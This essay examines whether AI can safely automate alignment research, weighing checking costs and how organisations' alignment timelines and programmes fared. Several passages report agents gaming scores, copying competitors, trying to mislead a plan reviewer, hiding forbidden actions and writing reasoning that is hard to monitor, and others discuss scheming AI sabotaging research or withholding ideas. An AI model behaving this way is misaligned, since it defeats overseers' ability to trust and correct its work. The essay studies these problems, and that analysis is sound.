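In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but experiments and mathematics usually settle disputes. Conceptual research has neither, so people can judge it only by thinking about it, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way.

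Alignment research includes experiments, mathematical proofs and conceptual questions. Carlsmith would automate the experimental part first, then use that labour to develop better ways of checking the conceptual part. This order is sensible, but it is a problem for Nesov, who hoped AI would continue theoretical programmes in particular. A computer can check the proofs in agent foundations, but whether the field's concepts apply to real AI systems is a conceptual question, and AI may produce answers faster than people can judge them.

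Errors could get through even if the AI is trying to help. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anybody finds the error.

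Their other main worry is that many studies may fail for the same reason. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals of its own. Ten AI-written studies then find no sign of scheming, and each result is three times as likely for an honest model as for a scheming one. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.002%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a scheming model would pass as easily as an honest one if it is wrong. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and a hundred more studies that rely on the same assumption would barely change it.

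Arcadia Impact's alignment team has already had trouble judging what its agents produce. Its essay *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs in which four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred findings. In one run, the scores rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought it had gone well. The team then questioned copies of the agents and found that one had abandoned its own research to copy a competitor, while another had submitted more than ten near-identical entries in the hope of a lucky score. In a more open-ended run, agents made about 150 submissions to a report that hardly changed. In the team's most successful run, the scoring failed because every agent quickly reached the top score, so the agents devised harder tests of their own and made real progress on those.

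Another objection is that the AI doing this work would not yet be aligned. Carlsmith answers that the first systems need only match the best human researchers, and that making AI of that level safe enough to use is probably easier than aligning superintelligence. People could also keep checking its work. He accepts that a scheming AI might sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas, and thinks that getting good work out of such a system would be frightening even if possible.

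Current agents need supervision even if they aren't scheming. In the August study, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly the agents repeated a run until the score came out higher, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reported. The rate is low enough for useful work, provided the monitor catches most of the cheating. *Aligning Autoresearch* gives some reason to doubt that it does, since it found that current agents are not good enough at finding such cheats.

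### Whether anyone will continue the programme

Charbel-Raphaël guessed that a short window makes long-term research about ten times less useful, even after allowing for AI help. Three uncertain conditions are enough to produce a reduction that large. Suppose a research programme is useful only if AI becomes good enough before it is too late, somebody chooses to continue that programme, and the results are correct and usable. If each condition has a 46% chance of being met given the ones before, the programme keeps about a tenth of its value. Long-term research could still be the best choice for someone with an unusual talent for theory, but not for someone who would be nearly as good at work on current models.

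Researchers have most influence over whether somebody continues their programme. One reader of Nesov's post expected the leaders of AI companies to decide what their AI systems research, so programmes those leaders don't respect would end. Another replied that outside researchers can use the same models. Costs so far suggest that both could be right. Anyone with a modest grant could pay $18,000 for a project like the weak-to-strong study, but OpenAI said that an effort like its Navier–Stokes project would cost a customer $15 million. Companies may also keep their strongest models to themselves. If progress becomes very fast, even a model released three months late could be far behind the newest ones inside the company.

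Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since people who have spent years on slow research would like to hear that it still matters. The argument may still be right, and its practical advice offers a partial test of their motives. People who plan to hand their work to AI should now be writing explanations for a newcomer, designing tests and recording dead ends. If they accept the argument but carry on exactly as before, they probably accepted it for comfort.

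### Six months at ten times the pace

Suppose the deadline is two years away and AI does ten times the field's usual research during the last six months. The steady field from the earlier examples has done 10,000 researcher-years of work and adds 2,000 a year. It would do 3,000 in the first 18 months and the equivalent of 10,000 in the last six. The total of 13,000 would normally take six and a half years. With logarithmic returns, the chance of success rises from 4.9% without AI help to 12%. The table shows how this changes if something else limits the pace.

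| Final six months | Researcher-years of usable work | Chance of success by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 1,000 | 4.9% |
| Ten times the usual research | 10,000 | 12% |
| The same, but people must check it, at a fifth of the effort of doing it | 5,000 | 8.5% |
| The same, but checking takes half the effort of doing it | 2,000 | 5.9% |
| The same, but each round needs a two-month experiment | 2,200 | 6.0% |

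The checking rows assume that nobody relies on a result until a person has checked it, and that every researcher spends those six months only on checking. If checking research takes a fraction c of the effort of doing it, people can check at most 1/c times the usual output. When c is a half, the limit is twice the usual pace, so an AI that works a hundred times as fast produces no more checked research than one that works twice as fast.

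In mathematics, Lean does nearly all the checking, so c is close to zero, which is probably a large part of why agents could do years of work in days. In alignment, better ways of checking could help more than faster agents, and researchers can start developing them before the AI arrives. Cutting c from a half to a fifth raises the chance of success from 5.9% to 8.5%. Wen and colleagues spent far less time checking their agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with them, but they expect later ideas to be harder to verify. Checking could also end up taking more effort than doing the work by hand, in which case AI labour would add nothing that people could safely use.

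In the last row, a round of research without AI takes three months of human work followed by a two-month experiment. AI cuts the human work to nine days but doesn't shorten the experiment, so a round takes 2.3 months instead of five. The field gets 2.2 times as much done, and even a much faster AI could never raise that above 2.5 times. As with serial depth, extra labour can't shorten the wait, and running many experiments at once avoids this limit only when none depends on another's results.

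Chen and colleagues expect this limit to matter more in the future. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers may need many long runs to measure it. An eight-month experiment can't fit into the final six months, so people who expect its result to matter should begin it before AI takes over the research.

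AI would speed up capabilities research as well, and that work is easier to check. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* noted that a company can measure its progress in building AI by its revenue, and can try again after a failure. Suppose dangerous AI is five years of ordinary capabilities research away, and AI does that research in six months. If the need to check results limits alignment research to twice its usual pace, the field does one year's worth of alignment work before dangerous AI arrives, instead of the five it would have done without automation.

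The example also shows the danger of leaving all the work for a final sprint. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once the finished system exists, which is one reason to plan for a sprint, but nobody knows how long a sprint would last. If the field stopped work now and waited for AI, a six-month sprint at ten times the usual pace would give it a 10% chance of success, compared with 12% if it had kept working. If the sprint lasted only two months, the chance would be 7.7% after working but 4.2% after waiting, which is lower than the 4.9% the field would have had with no AI help.

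## Announced windows and what became of them

Since 2023, several organisations have stated how much time they thought they had left, or how long a piece of alignment research should take, and have chosen their work accordingly. The outcomes are a rough test of time-remaining arguments, but only if we know why each plan changed. If a programme ended because of a dispute over resources, for example, its ending doesn't show whether its deadline was right.

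### Four years that lasted ten months

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, which OpenAI thought could arrive within the decade. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and then use it on a huge scale to work out how to align superintelligence.

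Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, asked Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, why he had chosen four years. Leike wanted a goal that was ambitious but achievable, and close enough to be useful even if AI advanced very fast. He worked backwards from mid-2027:

- By mid-2025, the team should know how to align the automated researcher, so that most of the remaining work was engineering.
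- By mid-2026, the automated researcher should be mostly finished.
- By mid-2027, it should have helped to solve the alignment of superintelligence.

Leike hoped to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research and so multiply its output by 10 to 1,000. Most of the research would therefore happen in the last year, and the chance of success would stay low for three years and then rise steeply. If the automated researcher were a year late, the team would lose nearly all the work it was counting on.

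The plan depended less on forecasts than its fixed date suggests. If models stayed too weak to help, the programme would take longer, but superintelligence would probably be further away too. The danger was that models would become capable enough to do the research but people couldn't tell whether to trust them. When Filan asked what would happen then, Leike said OpenAI would have to tell the public it had missed its goal, and might look for more time or a different approach.

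The team didn't even reach its first milestone. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and moved its remaining staff of about 25 to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to the promised computing power and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. Nobody had clearly defined the promise, which could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Most of these people said the shortage worsened after Sutskever took part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, though one said it had existed from the start.

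The programme ended with more than three years left, for reasons that had little to do with its deadline. In terms of P(T, E), OpenAI announced T but did not supply E, so we can't tell from the outcome whether four years was long enough or whether the approach would have worked. OpenAI had hoped that even a failure would help other people plan, and Leike expected it to provide evidence about how hard alignment is. By stopping so early, the company lost most of that evidence.

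Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then said the company would emphasize testing the models it was building much more than theoretical ways to make later ones safe. OpenAI thus moved towards work that would produce results sooner, although nobody had shown that the slower work was failing.

Some of the plan continued elsewhere. In December 2023 the team had published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, a problem Anthropic later gave its Claude agents. By the summer of 2026, when Leike's schedule called for a nearly finished automated researcher, AI agents could beat human researchers' ideas on well-defined alignment problems, but they still did badly at open-ended research and sometimes cheated. Leike was roughly right about when AI would be able to do some of this work, but nobody can yet trust AI with nearly all of it.

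### A programme that AI progress overtook

The clearest case of a plan that changed because AI moved faster is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. The programme aims to develop mathematical guarantees that AI systems' work is correct and safe. It had planned to fund a team to build specialised AI that could use its proof tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explains why David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled the competition for this money shortly before applications closed.

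The last four or five leading models had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. He now thought ordinary models would soon gain many of the abilities he had wanted a special team to develop, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. He moved the effort into a broader set of proof tools, with early uses in information technology, where results come faster. His leading idea was a firewall, mathematically proven to be secure, to protect systems such as power grids. In January 2026 he warned that the world might not have time to prepare for the risks of advanced AI.

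With faster progress, specialised AI was no longer worth funding because companies would build something as good anyway. Slow practical applications also became less attractive because their benefits might come too late. ARIA has since cancelled a second round of applications for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also describes a failed assumption. ARIA had meant the programme to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. This made sense only if companies might hold back the most dangerous models, and ARIA now considers that assumption disproved. It published a new plan in May 2026. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it.

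Dalrymple has become more hopeful about the outcome even though he expected less time. In July, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reported that he had cut his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to 5%. Transformer gives 5% as the bottom of his range and reports that he finds current models more aligned than he had expected.

These views are consistent, because the success curve can rise while the window shrinks. On the S-curves used earlier, a two-year window gives a 73% chance of success if the chance starts at 50%, while a ten-year window gives only 60% if the chance starts at 1%. Someone who learns that the deadline is closer should also ask whether the same AI progress has changed how hard the problem looks. But Dalrymple's hope is based partly on how today's models behave, so Leike's warning about "easy mode" applies to it.

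### When the research disappointed

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In a poll the previous autumn, most of its researchers had forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The median forecast was nine years, or about 2032, and the mean was 14.6 years, with one researcher forecasting 52 years. By December 2024 MIRI considered a catastrophe on the scale of extinction extremely likely unless governments agreed to suspend the most advanced AI research.

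A short window was only part of MIRI's reason for turning to policy work. In 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed, and the institute then spent years looking for better plans. In 2023 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. The public and politicians also took warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. It still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan it knew of.

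MIRI was in effect assuming a success curve that stays almost flat for nine years. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky went further and thought people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment. On that view, a longer window helps mainly if it produces more capable researchers. This helps explain the case for a halt that might last for decades.

Lisa Thiergart at MIRI disagreed. She thought research was the institute's greater strength beyond the short term, and wanted more technical work that could support safety standards and persuade government advisers and AI companies. She didn't expect much new regulation within one to three years.

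A reader of the announcement questioned the flat curve and thought researchers might solve technical alignment within ten years. By their count, only 10 to 20 people had developed original approaches, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists had likewise spent decades looking for the ether, a substance thought to carry light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. If the comparison is fair, MIRI's failed research is good evidence against the approaches it tried but much weaker evidence that alignment will take more than nine years.

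About three years into that window, governments haven't agreed to a halt and nobody has solved alignment, so we can't yet tell who was right. Even a solution in 2031 wouldn't prove that MIRI had chosen badly, because its staff might have contributed little to it.

Research results played a larger part when Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on complete reverse engineering, a choice that did not depend on a near deadline. The team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was disappointed by its own progress and other people's. Sparse autoencoders still made errors in reproducing a model's activity, and these showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers disabled part of a network, other parts often compensated, which made experiments hard to interpret. Networks designed to be understandable did not seem to be getting cheap enough for the most advanced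 models.

Wiblin reports that Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the essay, now thinks the most ambitious form of this research is probably dead. The essay is more cautious and accepts that full reverse engineering might succeed with more time and money. Better opportunities also influenced the team. Newer models show behaviour worth studying, such as hints of scheming, that earlier models didn't.

In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader complained that much of the safety field seemed to have given up on solving alignment and was settling for small reductions in risk. Another replied that most progress in the world comes from small improvements, and that many people do think such work can reduce the risk substantially. They disagree about how the chance of success grows as work accumulates. Small improvements are worth making even with little time left if risk falls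 gradually, but they may add almost nothing, however long people continue, if success requires a deep theory of intelligence.

A long-standing critic of this kind of interpretability thought the outcome had been foreseeable, but thanked Nanda for announcing it because "most people pivot quietly". Quiet pivots also limit what anyone can learn from public cases, since researchers who dropped a project because they misjudged the deadline have little reason to write about it.

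### Anthropic's 2027 targets

Dario Amodei's dates for interpretability were slightly inconsistent. He expected a reliable diagnostic tool to take five to ten years from April 2025, so it would arrive between 2030 and 2035. Even if his "country of geniuses" arrived as late as the end of 2027 and democracies then used the full two-year buffer, the window would close at the end of 2029, shortly before the earliest date for the tool.

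Anthropic's own 2027 target was tighter still. It may have meant something less demanding, but if it meant the same standard by the end of that year, researchers had about 2.7 years and would have to work roughly two to four times as fast as he forecast.

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a different response to the shortage of time in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had focused on fully understanding how neural networks work, but over the previous year it had shifted substantially towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Amodei had wanted to speed up a slow programme, but his company had since moved much of the effort to quicker projects.

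Lindsey's reasons concern problems that already exist. Anthropic needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to hide forbidden actions. It may also become harder to monitor models by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If people can learn less from what a model writes, they need tools that examine its internal activity more than before.

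The two interpretability teams have therefore made similar changes for partly different reasons. Google DeepMind's team was disappointed with the ambitious research, while Anthropic's had more urgent uses for its skills. Anthropic's change is not evidence that the slow programme failed and may even be a sign that it succeeded, since people investigating a real incident now have a use for methods that began as basic research.

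It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic meets the 2027 target. "By 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of the year, and nobody can check whether a method finds most of a model's problems without knowing how many the model has. Researchers can plant flaws and count how many the method finds, as Anthropic has done, but flaws that arise by accident may be harder to detect.

Another of Anthropic's goals was much easier to judge. In February 2026 the company said that by January 1, 2027 it would have an internal method for getting round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The company had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal with an automated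 system on October 6, almost three months early.

Anthropic chose a result it could measure by comparison and a date less than a year away. But it judged its own success, and the goal was to prevent people from misusing AI, which is a different problem from alignment. We also can't infer from one success how often Anthropic meets its dates, or whether it could set an equally clear test for a deceptive superintelligence.

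### Would more time have changed the decision?

Asking what each organisation would have done if it had expected another 20 years can help separate the effect of the deadline from other influences. The answer below for Google DeepMind comes from its own statement. The others are judgements based on the reasons each organisation gave or, for OpenAI, on what insiders told Kahn.

| Decision | Main reasons | With 20 years left |
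|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ends Superalignment | Resignations and a dispute over computing power | Probably the same |
| ARIA drops specialised AI and slow applications | AI progressed faster than planned | Probably different |
| MIRI puts policy first | Failed research, a nearer deadline and a more receptive public | Uncertain |
| Google DeepMind's team drops full reverse engineering | Disappointing results and better opportunities | Much the same, by its own account |
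| Anthropic's team favours quicker work | Misbehaviour and less readable reasoning in current models | Partly the same |

Of these decisions, only ARIA's clearly depended on the pace of AI. A near deadline may have made the others easier to accept, but it doesn't explain them well. People who cite these changes as proof that slow alignment research is no longer worth doing are reading too much into them.

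The cases also cannot show that switching to faster work was right, because an organisation that stops its slower work gives up the chance to learn what that work would have achieved. Interpretability may eventually offer a comparison, because Leo Gao's team at OpenAI is still pursuing the ambitious programme. The case for the other teams' decisions will look weaker if Gao's team can fully explain a useful model in a few years, and stronger if its work remains confined to small models.

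### What it costs to name a date

Ord warned in March that people who name a single year for transformative AI risk their own reputation and that of everyone associated with them. Forecasters may mean the year as a median, but most listeners take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. He expected this to be a particular problem in 2027, because many people had heard of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others that media outlets often reported as a firm prediction.

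A co-author has explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. His median moved to 2028 when the draft was nearly finished, and changing the story would have taken a lot of work. Another co-author's median was 2031. One reader thought the group should have chosen a year between 2028 and 2030, since the public might dismiss the whole warning once 2027 had passed.

Others defended the early date. If AI could cause a disaster much sooner than most people expect, people should hear about it even if it is less than 50% likely, because they can't prepare for a scenario that nobody describes. Events in a detailed scenario also tend to happen sooner than its authors forecast, because the authors can't include delays they haven't thought of. In the same way, someone might list the steps of a project and find that they add up to four months, but still expect it to take six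 because something usually goes wrong.

A missed early date should do much less damage than Ord fears. Take two forecasters who seem equally credible. One gives a 27% chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2028, as Kokotajlo did for a similar milestone, and the other gives 5%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the probability that the first has the better forecast falls only from 50% to 43%. If it does, that probability rises to 84%.

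Confident claims that AI will arrive by a certain year deserve less forgiveness. In February 2025 Amodei said that a "country of geniuses" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Suppose he meant a 95% chance, and another forecaster said 50%. If 2030 ends without such AI, a reader who initially thought either forecast equally likely to be the better one should now give Amodei's a 9% chance. Forecasters should be faulted according to the probability they gave, but the public is more likely to remember the year.

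If a scenario persuades governments to slow AI down, its early date can also pass without the predicted event, and the forecasters will seem to have been wrong about the danger. They can reduce this problem by saying in advance that the date assumes no slowdown, as the AI Futures Project's forecasts now do. The 2027 date may still prove right, since the November forecasts put the automation of AI research in that year.

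Ord suggests telling the public that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another suggestion was to give the dates by which the chance reaches 25%, 50% and 75%, but the person who had asked for advice doubted that most of his friends would follow three numbers. Ord's sentence is easier to understand, and a single year without transformative AI can't prove it wrong.

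People can lose credibility over how hard they say alignment is, as well as over the dates they give. When MIRI announced its new strategy, a reader worried that it would tell everyone alignment was very hard and researchers would then appear to make progress. Most people wouldn't be able to tell whether the progress was real, the reader thought, and might stop listening to MIRI about other dangers too. Part of this has happened, as Dalrymple and others now find current models better behaved than they expected.

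One reply was that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it proves wrong. Another respondent said they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that alignment won't be solved in time. That is a good reason to state the premise openly, even at some risk to MIRI's reputation. Politicians asked to halt a technology for decades need to know what the request depends on and what evidence would justify ending the halt.
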